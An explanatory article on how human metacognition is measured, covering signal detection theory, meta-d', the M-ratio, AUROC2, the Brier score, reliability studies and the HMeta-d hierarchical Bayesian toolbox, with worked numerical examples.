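# Measuring metacognition with meta-d' and HMeta-d: the methods of Stephen Fleming and colleagues

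## What does it mean to measure metacognition, and why are simple correlations not enough?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking. A student uses it when she decides she has revised enough, and a witness uses it when he says he is only fairly sure he recognizes a face. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, recount a classroom scene from a well-known 1979 paper by the psychologist John Flavell, in which children studied some material until they said they were ready. The older children usually were ready and recalled it perfectly, but the younger ones usually were not.

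Both groups expressed confidence, but they differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Much laboratory work on metacognition now tries to measure that relation. In a typical experiment, a person makes a long series of small decisions, each with a right answer, and rates their confidence after each one. Such experiments cover only part of what people mean by metacognition. Katyal and Fleming point out that this approach leaves out long-standing beliefs about one's own abilities, and judgements about one's feelings, which an experimenter cannot score as right or wrong.

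Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed meta-d' (read "meta-d-prime"), the central measure in this work. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) argued that existing measures mixed up metacognition with response habits and skill at the task, and they proposed meta-d' as a replacement. Stephen Fleming, then at the University of Oxford and New York University, later worked with Lau to review the family of measures and separate the concepts behind them in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014). He was at University College London by the time he released a toolbox for fitting the model to whole groups of people, in *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017). Maniscalco divides the credit the same way in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page where he distributes his own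 code.

### Signal detection theory and a worked example

The type 1 task is to make a judgement about the world, such as whether a pattern is tilted left (stimulus S1) or right (stimulus S2). The type 2 task is to rate one's confidence in that judgement. High confidence is appropriate only when the type 1 answer is correct.

Signal detection theory models how people make the type 1 judgement when their information is noisy. It treats the evidence an observer gets from a stimulus as a single number, which noise causes to vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind of stimulus, with equal spread and different means. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d', the observer's sensitivity. The observer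 answers "S2" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two distributions, and a positive criterion means the observer is biased against answering "S2".

Two observable proportions are enough to recover both numbers. The hit rate is the share of S2 trials on which the observer answers "S2", and the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 trials on which the observer gives that same answer. Let z convert a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. The model then implies that z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c and z(false-alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other, and adding them, gives:

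- d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

If an observer becomes less willing to say "S2", both the hit rate and the false alarm rate fall, but under the model's assumptions d' doesn't change. Researchers wanted a measure of performance on the type 2 task that was also unaffected by response bias.

Fleming includes a small data set in his tutorial, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 3:

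| | "S1", rating 3 | "S1", rating 2 | "S1", rating 1 | "S2", rating 1 | "S2", rating 2 | "S2", rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 shown (186 trials) | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| S2 shown (146 trials) | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The hit rate is 128/146, or 0.877, and the false-alarm rate is 16/186, or 0.086. Their z values are 1.16 and −1.37, so d' is about 2.52 and c is about 0.10. This subject is good at the task and has a very slight bias towards answering "S1".

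For the type 2 analysis, forget which stimulus appeared and sort the trials by whether the answer was right:

| | Rating 3 | Rating 2 | Rating 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 189 | 77 | 32 | 298 |
| Wrong | 4 | 12 | 18 | 34 |

The subject gave the top rating to 63% of the correct answers and 12% of the errors, so the ratings carry information about accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings distinguish correct answers from errors. It needs to be separated from metacognitive bias, which is the tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of whether the answer is correct. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) state the sensible standard that a measure of sensitivity should depend on the information available for the confidence judgement, not on where the person places the cut-offs.

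### Phi, gamma and type 2 d'

The obvious way to measure metacognition is to correlate confidence with correctness. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two when correct answers and high confidence are coded as 1, and errors and low confidence as 0.

Memory researchers have mostly preferred the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which compares every correct answer with every error. In the example there are 298 × 34 = 10,132 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 7,056 pairs and the lower rating in 820, and the other 2,256 are ties. Gamma is the difference between the first two counts divided by their sum, (7,056 − 820)/(7,056 + 820), or 0.79. It can range from −1 to 1. The psychologist Thomas Nelson recommended gamma in 1984 because it assumes nothing about distributions. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey of 64 metacognition articles from 2000 to 2008 in which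 half used gamma, and Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, found that it was still by far the most common index in the field.

Fleming and Lau reject both correlations because bias contaminates them. In their extreme case, a subject knows perfectly well which answers were shaky but rates every answer "low" out of shyness. Every pair is then a tie, so gamma is zero divided by zero. Ties are a problem in ordinary data too, because the formula for gamma drops them. Higham and Higham take one hypothetical set of 50 memory judgements and sort the ratings into ten bins, then five, then two. Gamma rises from 0.904 to 0.915 to 0.932, although the underlying judgements are the same.

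A natural fix is to apply the type 1 d' formula to confidence ratings. High confidence after a correct answer counts as a type 2 hit, and high confidence after an error counts as a type 2 false alarm. Type 2 d' is then z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate), which seems like it should be unaffected by bias.

The formula only works if the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors both follow normal distributions with equal spread, which they cannot do if the type 1 model holds. When the observer says "S2", the evidence on correct trials comes from the part of the S2 bell curve above the criterion, so one side of the curve is cut off. The evidence on errors comes from the part of the S1 bell curve above the criterion, which is only a tail. Maniscalco and Lau add that the normal assumption also fits real type 2 data badly.

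The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Take an observer with d' = 2 and c = 0 who rates confidence "high" whenever the evidence lies more than some fixed distance from the criterion. The ratings use all the evidence that went into the answer, so this is an ideal observer, whose metacognition could not be better. Maniscalco and Lau work out the case where the distance is 1 and get a type 2 hit rate of 0.59 and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.14. Repeating the calculation for a more cautious and a more generous use of "high" gives this:

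| "High" means evidence more than this far from the criterion | Share of answers rated high | Phi | Gamma | Type 2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1.12 |

The rows differ only in how willing the observer is to say "high". Yet the cautious observer's metacognition looks best when measured with gamma and worst when measured with phi.

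The same problem appears in real data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data sets. To isolate bias, he recoded people's ratings so that the same answers looked more or less confident. The more confident version raised phi by 0.81 standard deviations on average and lowered gamma by 0.61. Two laboratories could therefore study the same two groups, one of which reports higher confidence, and disagree about which has better insight because one laboratory used phi and the other used gamma.

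### Single self-ratings and the Dunning–Kruger effect

Researchers in much of clinical and social psychology use a cruder method. They ask people once to rate their memory on a scale of 1 to 10, test it, and treat the gap between the rating and the test result as lack of insight. Fleming and Lau object that a large gap has at least two possible causes. The person may dislike giving themselves a low mark, which is bias, or may be unable to tell when their memory fails, which is poor sensitivity. One rating per person cannot separate the two causes, however large the sample.

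The best-known result built on such ratings is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. In one of Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original tests of logical reasoning, people who scored around the 12th percentile placed themselves on average at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that incompetence keeps people from noticing it. Fleming and Lau saw two possible explanations. The first, which would be unremarkable, is that people who perform badly have little good evidence to go on, so their confidence ratings are bound to be noisier. The second, more interesting possibility is that skill and self-monitoring draw on the same resources, so unskilled people make worse use of even the evidence they have. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a confidence rating for every answer.

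In a preregistered study by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), 151 students and graduates solved 90 two-choice pattern puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. In their overall self-ratings, less skilled participants overestimated themselves more, as is usual. Metacognitive sensitivity, measured with meta-d', rose with performance (a rank correlation of 0.66). The share of the available evidence that people used when rating their confidence did not rise with performance (−0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Poor performers were also less confident on individual puzzles, whereas the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts that they would be more confident.

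That favours the unremarkable reading, though the findings on how well people use evidence are weaker than the rest. As McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge, the index has d' in its denominator, so we would expect it to fall as d' rises for arithmetic reasons alone. This could hide a modest positive link. The participants were also all university-educated, which leaves out much of the range of skill.

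The Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the worst performers overestimate themselves most, can appear when everyone gives similar self-ratings. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe a clear example from an earlier study by another group, in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves at around 7 out of 10. Overestimation is the self-rating minus the score, so if the ratings are constant, the worst performers will always seem to overestimate most. Yet when asked about each quiz item separately, the same poor performers were considerably less certain than the good ones.

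### The type 2 ROC curve

The area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC2, avoids most of these objections. It doesn't assume normal distributions, and it uses every level of the confidence scale instead of dividing it into "high" and "low".

In the earlier example, if only a rating of 3 counts as high, the type 2 hit rate is 189/298 = 0.634 and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 4/34 = 0.118. If ratings of 2 and 3 both count as high, the rates become 266/298 = 0.893 and 16/34 = 0.471. We can plot these two points with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical, add the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and join the points with straight lines. The area under the lines is about 0.81. Ratings unrelated to correctness would give 0.5, and perfect ratings would give 1.

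The number is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen error. Ties, which gamma discards, count as half. The pairs counted earlier for gamma give the same result: (7,056 + 1,128)/10,132 = 0.81.

Fleming and Lau describe AUROC2 as free of bias in theory, because a more generous rater should move along the same curve without changing its shape. With a coarse scale, bias still has some effect, because straight lines between a few points cut off part of the area under the true curve, and how much they cut off depends on where the points fall. The ideal observer in the table above has a true AUROC2 of about 0.80, but a single high/low cut gives 0.59, 0.73 or 0.70, depending on the row. This probably partly explains why Rahnev found that AUROC2 also rose, by about half a standard deviation, when he recoded ratings upwards. Uneven cut-offs also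 distort the result. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, an observer is strict about confidence after "S1" answers and lax after "S2" answers, and the overall type 2 hit rate drops from 0.59 to 0.54 at the same false-alarm rate, even though the evidence is unchanged.

These problems are minor and fixable compared with the dependence on task performance. Under the signal detection model with a central criterion, an ideal observer has an AUROC2 of about 0.66 when d' is 1, 0.80 when d' is 2 and 0.90 when d' is 3. Metacognition is perfect in all three cases, and only the ease of the task for the observer differs. The example subject's AUROC2 of 0.81 therefore can't be called good or bad without knowing what an ideal observer would score at the same d' of 2.52.

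The effect in real data is very large. Rahnev compared easy and hard conditions across three data sets and found that AUROC2 was higher in the easy conditions by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, phi by 1.3 and gamma by almost 3. Gamma's increase conflicts with a requirement set by Nelson, who advocated gamma but had written that a measure of this kind should have no built-in relation to performance on the underlying task.

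One remedy is to adjust the difficulty until everyone performs equally well, then compare AUROC2. Katyal and Fleming warn that the usual method, a staircase that changes the difficulty during the task, can inflate scores because people can use the changing difficulty as a cue to how confident to be. Matching performance is sometimes impossible, for instance between a visual task and a memory task.

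The alternative is to model how metacognitive sensitivity depends on performance. Someone who performs at chance gets half the answers right by luck and cannot tell which ones, so performance limits how high sensitivity can be. Fleming and Lau call sensitivity relative to that limit metacognitive efficiency. They recommend computing it from meta-d', which expresses the information in the confidence ratings in the same units as d'. They think it reasonable to assume that a person has a characteristic efficiency in a domain such as memory, however difficult the test, but no formula can guarantee this.

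### Calibration is something else

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she forecasts a 60% chance of rain. In metacognition, calibration is how closely a person's stated probability of being right matches how often they are right. It is defined only if the ratings are probabilities. A "3" in the running example doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so we can measure that subject's sensitivity but not their calibration.

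The standard score for probability judgements is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all answers. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau use a decomposition of it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome term + calibration error − resolution

The outcome term is the proportion correct times the proportion wrong, and reflects only how hard the task was. The calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the actual success rate of the answers given that probability, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the average squared gap between each of those success rates and the overall success rate. It grows as the ratings better separate right answers from wrong ones, so it has the same role as sensitivity in the signal detection approach.

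In their example, a woman gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right. She states 90% confidence for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong answer.

- Outcome term: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Calibration error: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.256 = 0.262
- Resolution: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24
- Brier score: 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262

She is badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 86% when only 60% of her answers are correct. But she rated every correct answer higher than every wrong one, so her AUROC2 is 1.

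Her resolution is already as high as it can be, because resolution can never exceed the outcome term and hers equals it. Fleming and Lau remark that it could be higher if she chose more diverse ratings, but this does not follow from their own formula. The mistake seems to come from describing resolution in words as the variance of the probability assessments, when the formula uses the variance of the success rates. If she said 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 80%, her calibration error would fall to zero and her resolution would stay at 0.24.

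Someone else also gets 60% right and says "60%" after every answer. That person has perfect calibration, zero resolution, and a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than her 0.262. So a person with no idea which answers are wrong gets a better Brier score than one who can identify every error.

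## How is meta-d' calculated, and does dividing it by d' remove the effect of task performance?

The subject in Fleming's tutorial data had a d' of 2.52 and an AUROC2 of 0.81. We can use signal detection theory to calculate the AUROC2 that an ideal observer with the same d' would have.

For each of the two answers, d' and the type 1 criterion determine the whole type 2 ROC curve, and the confidence criteria only determine which points on it we see. Suppose an ideal observer with a d' of 2.52 spread their ratings over the correct answers exactly as this subject did. On average, the ideal observer would rate 3.4 of the 34 errors a 3 and 15.3 of them a 2 or 3, compared with 4 and 16 for the subject. The ideal observer's AUROC2 would be 0.82, so this subject's metacognition is close to the best possible under the model.

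We calculate meta-d' by finding the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed type 2 ROC curves.

### The equations

An observer who uses k levels of confidence needs one criterion, c, to choose an answer and 2(k − 1) criteria to rate confidence, with k − 1 on each side of c. With three levels, the five criteria divide the evidence scale into six regions, which correspond to the six columns of the tutorial data.

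For "S2" answers, let c₁ be the type 1 criterion, c₂ to c_k the confidence criteria in increasing order, and c_(k+1) infinity. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Maniscalco and Lau give the probability of confidence level y as:

- S2 shown (correct): [Φ(c_(y+1) − d'/2) − Φ(c_y − d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d'/2)]
- S1 shown (error): [Φ(c_(y+1) + d'/2) − Φ(c_y + d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d'/2)]

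The top of each fraction is the area under the bell curve between two neighbouring criteria. The bottom is the whole area on the "S2" side, because we are only looking at trials answered "S2". The formulas for "S1" answers are the mirror image.

To fit the model, we relabel its parameters meta-d', meta-c and so on, and search for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. That means maximising

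log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P(y | s, r)

where n(y, s, r) is the number of trials with rating y, stimulus s and response r. How often the subject was right does not enter this sum, because every probability already takes the stimulus and the response as given. Meta-d' can therefore come out different from d'.

The confidence criteria can take any values as long as they stay in order. The constraint meta-c' = c', where c' = c/d', ties meta-c to the subject's actual response bias. Maniscalco and Lau explain this choice with an observer who has d' = 3 and c = 1. This criterion lies two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the centre of the S2 distribution. If d' were 1 and c stayed at 1, the criterion would be well past that centre, a much more extreme bias. Keeping c' at 1/3 moves the criterion to 0.33, again two thirds of the way.

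The confidence criteria for the two answers are independent, so being strict after "S1" and lax after "S2" does not lower a person's meta-d'. Maniscalco and Lau admit that this is debatable, since poor coordination between the two sets of criteria could also count as a metacognitive failing.

The model also assumes that the S1 and S2 distributions have equal spread. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers for whom this was false, and found that an equal-spread model could still fit the data well if it let metacognition differ between the two answers. Likewise, an unequal-spread model could fit data from observers whose spreads were equal but whose metacognition differed between answers. So if people's confidence is more informative after "I saw it" than after "I didn't", the cause could be metacognition or the spread of the sensory evidence. Maniscalco now advises users to assume equal spread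 unless they can estimate the spreads without using confidence ratings, for example by varying the rewards for each answer.

Another assumption is that the confidence criteria stay constant. If a person's standard for giving a confidence rating of 3 changes during the session, the ratings become less informative and meta-d' falls, even if the person has lost none of the evidence.

### A worked example

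With two confidence levels and no response bias, the equations become simple. Let m be half of meta-d' and put the confidence criteria at −t and +t. Then:

- P(high | correct) = [1 − Φ(t − m)] / Φ(m)
- P(high | error) = [1 − Φ(t + m)] / [1 − Φ(m)]

Take a subject with d' = 2, who is therefore right 84% of the time. She reports high confidence on 68.9% of her correct answers and 42.0% of her errors. We can try different values of meta-d', each time choosing t so that the model gets the 68.9% right:

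| Meta-d' | Predicted share of errors rated high |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 23% |
| 1.6 | 32% |
| 1.2 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 47% |

The matching meta-d' is 1.2, where m and t are both 0.6. As a check, 0.5/0.726 = 0.689 and 0.115/0.274 = 0.420. She answers like an observer with a d' of 2, but her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.2. Her M-ratio, meta-d' divided by d', is 0.6.

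With two confidence levels, the model has two equations and two unknowns, so the fit is exact. With more levels, the model usually can't match every point on the curves, so the software finds the parameter values that make the observed data most likely.

The M-ratio is 1 for all ideal observers, but their AUROC2 can differ. For example, two ideal observers might have d' = 1 and d' = 2, with confidence criteria at t = d'/2. With a single cut between high and low confidence, AUROC2 is (1 + type 2 hit rate − type 2 false-alarm rate)/2, which is about 0.60 for the first observer and 0.73 for the second.

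### What a high or low ratio means

Fleming simulated an observer with d' = 2 and then added noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings, without changing the answers. The estimated d' stayed at 2.0, but meta-d'/d' dropped to about 64%. In a similar simulation by Maniscalco and Lau, the added noise was as large as the noise already in the evidence, and meta-d' fell from 2 to 1.07.

Noise in confidence lowers the ratio in these simulations, but a low ratio in a real person may have another cause. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory" because quite different mechanisms can produce the same value. For example, forgetting the stimulus before giving the rating would lower meta-d', as would the wandering criteria described above.

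Subjects can have a ratio above 1, meaning they outperform the ideal observer, because that observer uses all the evidence that went into the answer but nothing else. Fleming points out that people may keep processing the stimulus after they respond, and so notice a mistake they have just made. They may also know something else about their performance, such as that they weren't paying attention. Mixing easy and hard trials in an experiment can also push the ratio above 1, because subjects can use the difficulty as a cue, as they can with a staircase.

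Extreme ratios are also more common when each person completes few trials. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) found that among people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. A low d' makes extreme ratios more likely because any error in meta-d' is divided by a smaller number. An error of 0.3 in meta-d' changes the ratio by 0.15 when d' is 2, and by 0.6 when d' is 0.5.

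Subtracting d' instead of dividing by it avoids that instability, but it corrects poorly for performance. Suppose someone picks confidence ratings at random on two tasks, one with a d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 3. The ratings are equally useless on both, so meta-d' and the ratio meta-d'/d' are zero each time, but the difference meta-d' − d' is −1 on the first task and −3 on the second.

Some researchers take the logarithm of the ratio meta-d'/d'. Fleming does this so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 count as equally far from 1 (−0.69 and +0.69 on a log scale). However, negative ratios have no logarithm. Guggenmos set every ratio below 0.1 to 0.1 before taking logs and got a very lopsided distribution with a long tail of low values. He prefers to cap the ratios at a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.6.

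### Testing independence from performance

If the signal detection model is right, an ideal observer's M-ratio stays at 1 whatever the difficulty of the task. An imperfect observer's ratio may still change with difficulty.

Guggenmos tested this with the Confidence Database, a public collection that then held 145 data sets. His full sample included 6,912 people, but the main analyses used only the 1,757 who met his limits on number of trials and d'. Because d' is the denominator of the ratio, chance errors in d' could create a negative correlation between the two if both were calculated from the same trials. He therefore calculated d' from one half of each person's trials and the ratio from the other half.

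The ratio meta-d'/d' still fell by 0.08 for each extra unit of d' (standard error 0.03), and the difference meta-d' − d' fell by 0.17. Capping the ratios hardly changed their slope, and fitting all participants together with Fleming's hierarchical method made it steeper, at −0.19. Taking the log of the ratio removed the slope, although a weak negative rank correlation remained when participants were pooled across studies.

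A typical ratio in the database is about 0.8, so a drop of 0.08 is about a tenth. That is tolerable in many experiments. But in a large online study, researchers could easily detect a gap of that size between two groups that differ in skill and mistake it for a gap in metacognition.

Guggenmos also simulated observers whose confidence had a constant amount of added noise. Their meta-d'/d' ratios fell towards zero as performance approached chance, and declined slightly once d' rose above about 2. This suggests that at least part of the relationship between the ratio and performance is an artefact. The simulation can't show that all of it is, because skilled people might really have better or worse metacognition than unskilled people.

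Rahnev avoided that problem by comparing easy and hard trials from the same people. He created eight of his 17 measures by applying the ratio and difference corrections to older measures such as gamma and AUROC2. He used six data sets, all from two-choice perceptual tasks.

Rahnev first tested whether the measures get worse when confidence ratings are made less accurate. On some trials, he lowered confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. In one data set, the average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 when he altered 2%, 4% and 6% of the trials. All 17 measures indicated worse metacognition, and Rahnev concludes that all are valid. But this test is easy to pass. Even the phi correlation, which depends heavily on performance and bias, passes it.

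The measures differ much more on the tests for contamination. On average, meta-d' was 2.47 standard deviations higher on easy trials than on hard ones, while the M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower. Every ratio measure fell on easier trials in every data set, so dividing by d' seems to overcorrect slightly, as Guggenmos also found. Subtracting d' overcorrected more: meta-d' − d' was 0.58 standard deviations lower on easy trials.

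The M-ratio controlled less well for metacognitive bias. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, the M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations and meta-d' by 0.44. A treatment that makes patients more confident without improving their insight may therefore raise their M-ratio slightly.

The experimenters changed the rewards and the frequency of each stimulus to push people towards one answer or the other. Response bias had no significant effect on any measure, but the evidence is thin because it comes from ten people who used a two-point confidence scale.

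### Reliability

To correlate metacognition with age, brain structure or psychiatric symptoms, researchers need a score that stays roughly the same when they retest the same person, but the M-ratio often changes too much between tests.

Guggenmos measured split-half reliability (which he calls test-retest reliability) by correlating scores from alternate trials of the same session. With fewer than 400 trials in each half, the correlation was 0.6 or lower. It rose to about 0.7 with 400–600 trials and 0.85 with 600–800. In his simulations with 400–600 trials, reliability fell from about 0.8 when observers got 80% of answers right to 0.4 when they got 60% right. He recommends at least 400 trials and a success rate of around 80%. Studies in which people gave their answer and confidence in a single response had an average reliability of 0.83, against 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

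Rahnev reports much higher split-half reliability than Guggenmos, with 0.85 for the M-ratio from only 100 trials. He attributes the gap to his choice of large data sets and to analysing one difficulty level at a time, whereas many of the studies Guggenmos used mixed several conditions. That may explain part of the gap, but Rahnev's reliability also rises more than expected with the number of trials. Averaged over all 17 measures, it was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100, while the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives only about 0.60 after such a doubling. Guggenmos's figures would be a safer basis for planning a study.

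Rahnev found much lower reliability across days. In the one data set that allowed the test, 70 people did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's reliability was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, while that of d' was 0.84 with 400. Meta-d' reached 0.71, but this may only reflect its strong dependence on d', which is stable. A weak correlation between the M-ratio and a lasting trait is therefore hard to interpret, since noise in the ratio would weaken the correlation even if the true relationship were strong.

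### Models of where confidence comes from

An alternative to the M-ratio is to write down how confidence goes wrong and estimate the size of the fault directly. Rahnev tested two measures of this kind. Meta-noise comes from a model in which the confidence criteria jump around from trial to trial, following a lognormal distribution so that they never cross the type 1 criterion. Meta-uncertainty comes from a model called CASANDRE, in which people are unsure how noisy their own perception is. Their results are close to those of the M-ratio in most respects:

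| Measure | Precision in the damage test | Shift between easy and hard trials (SDs, ignoring direction) | Shift with recoded confidence (SDs, ignoring direction) | Reliability across days, 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 0.65 | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Meta-d' − d' | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Meta-noise | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

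Precision here is the average drop in a measure after damage, divided by the measure's ordinary fluctuations. Meta-uncertainty has low precision because it is hard to estimate from a few hundred trials. Its tiny shift between easy and hard trials is also less impressive for this reason, since random noise in a measure shrinks any standardised effect.

Rahnev recommends keeping the M-ratio as the default because it is already the standard and no other measure is clearly better. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about equally well. He expects model-based measures to replace the M-ratio eventually, partly because they can combine several difficulty levels into one score. For now, he advises researchers to use a single difficulty level with d' above 1, and to check results against meta-noise or meta-uncertainty when performance or confidence might explain them.

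Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty can't go below zero, so neither can represent someone whose confidence draws on more information than their answer did. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, add a parameter for this called confidence boost, which improves the evidence behind the rating, while confidence noise degrades it. A boost of 0 means the rating uses the same evidence as the answer, and a boost of 1 means it is based directly on the stimulus.

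Noise and boost can cancel each other out. In one of Mamassian and de Gardelle's examples, an observer with noise of 0.5 and a boost of 0.2 produces exactly the same type 2 hit and false-alarm rates as one with noise of 1.39 and a boost of 1. To compare observers on a common scale, they calculate how much noise each would need if their boost were 1. This observer would need 1.39 and an ideal observer 1.60. Efficiency is the squared ratio, (1.60/1.39)², or about 1.3. So a person with noisy confidence can still score above 1, and an M-ratio near 1 could also result from a mixture of noise and boost. Separating the two requires more than two confidence levels or more than two stimulus strengths.

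Recent work has also challenged the idea that the M-ratio assumes nothing about how confidence is generated. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) reports simulations of six possible mechanisms. Only one kept the ratio independent of performance, response bias and confidence criteria. In that mechanism, a person answers using one sample of evidence, then rates their confidence using a fresh, independent sample. The second sample comes from a bell curve cut off at the decision criterion, so it can't contradict the answer. Each of the other five mechanisms produced a bias under at least some settings, ranging from negligible to very large.

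The M-ratio assumes that people's confidence judgments arise from a particular mechanism. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, a talk at the TeaP 2026 conference of experimental psychologists, Rausch compared that mechanism with ten others in 13 experiments. At least one alternative fitted better in every experiment, and Rausch concludes that the field's reliance on the M-ratio is misplaced.

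That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model that fits second best can still give a usable measure, and in the simulations the bias is sometimes negligible. There is also no agreed replacement, partly because the best-fitting model in Rausch's analysis depended on the task. One model fitted best when people judged line lengths and another when they judged the number of dots. In three tasks with hard-to-see patterns or moving dots, the best fits came from models in which people also consider how reliable their evidence is. Shekhar (2023) compared 14 models, and the one behind meta-noise fitted best in two of three experiments.

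Metacognition can also be measured without a model of the evidence. Also at TeaP 2026, Meyen, Göppert and Franz, in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, proposed scoring the information in confidence ratings on a scale from 0, the lowest amount possible at a given accuracy, to 1, the highest. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, announced plans to run Rahnev's tests on measures of this type, but had no results yet.

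## What does HMeta-d add, and when can its results be trusted?

If the subject in Fleming's tutorial had completed 50 trials instead of 332, with the same response rates, we would expect about five errors and a slightly better than even chance that none had a rating of 3. Zero counts like this can make the calculation fail. With two confidence levels, for example, a subject who rates some correct answers "high" but no errors "high" gets an infinite meta-d'.

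The usual fix is padding, or adding a small number such as 0.25 to every cell before fitting. Six of the twelve cells in the tutorial data are for errors. Adding 0.25 to each would add 1.5 invented errors, spread evenly over the three ratings, to the five real ones, which is enough to change the result.

Fitting each person separately also loses information when researchers compare groups. In a typical patient study, they calculate one M-ratio per person and compare the two groups with a t-test, which gives a ratio from 50 trials the same weight as a ratio from 500. Fleming wrote HMeta-d for patient and brain imaging studies, where people often can't complete many trials.

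### Priors and hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution over the same values. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and it gets wider when there is less data.

A hierarchical model estimates each person's value and the distribution of values in the group at the same time. The group has more influence on a person's estimate when that person's data are poor. Suppose the M-ratios in a group centre on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, and one person's ratings give a ratio of 0.3. If that person did few trials and the standard error of their log ratio is 0.6, a simple hierarchical model moves their estimate most of the way to the group centre, to about 0.66.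 If they did many trials and the standard error is 0.15, their estimate moves only to 0.36.

### The model

For subject i, with M standing for the M-ratio, the core of HMeta-d is:

- meta-d'ᵢ = Mᵢ × d'ᵢ
- log Mᵢ = μ + ξ × δᵢ
- δᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)
- μ ~ Normal(0, 1)

HMeta-d models the confidence counts with a multinomial distribution, in which a trial has a fixed probability of receiving each confidence level. Every combination of stimulus and answer has its own distribution, and the equations for meta-d' in the previous section set the probabilities. An empty cell is a confidence level that was never used for that combination, so the counts need no padding. The confidence criteria also come from group distributions, with very loose priors.

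In HMeta-d, d' is a nuisance quantity, one that the model needs but the analysis doesn't aim to measure. By default, the toolbox calculates each subject's d' from their answers with the usual formula and then holds it fixed. Groups can therefore differ in skill without this being counted as a difference in efficiency. However, the credible interval for the M-ratio then leaves out the uncertainty in d'. Fleming provides an option to estimate d' jointly with the other parameters.

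The log scale treats halving and doubling alike, and it lets the model use a normal distribution for a quantity that can't be negative. Exponentiating μ gives the group's median ratio, not its mean. If log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% higher than the median, so HMeta-d's group figure will tend to be lower than a plain average of individual ratios. The model also can't represent a person whose confidence is higher on errors than on correct answers.

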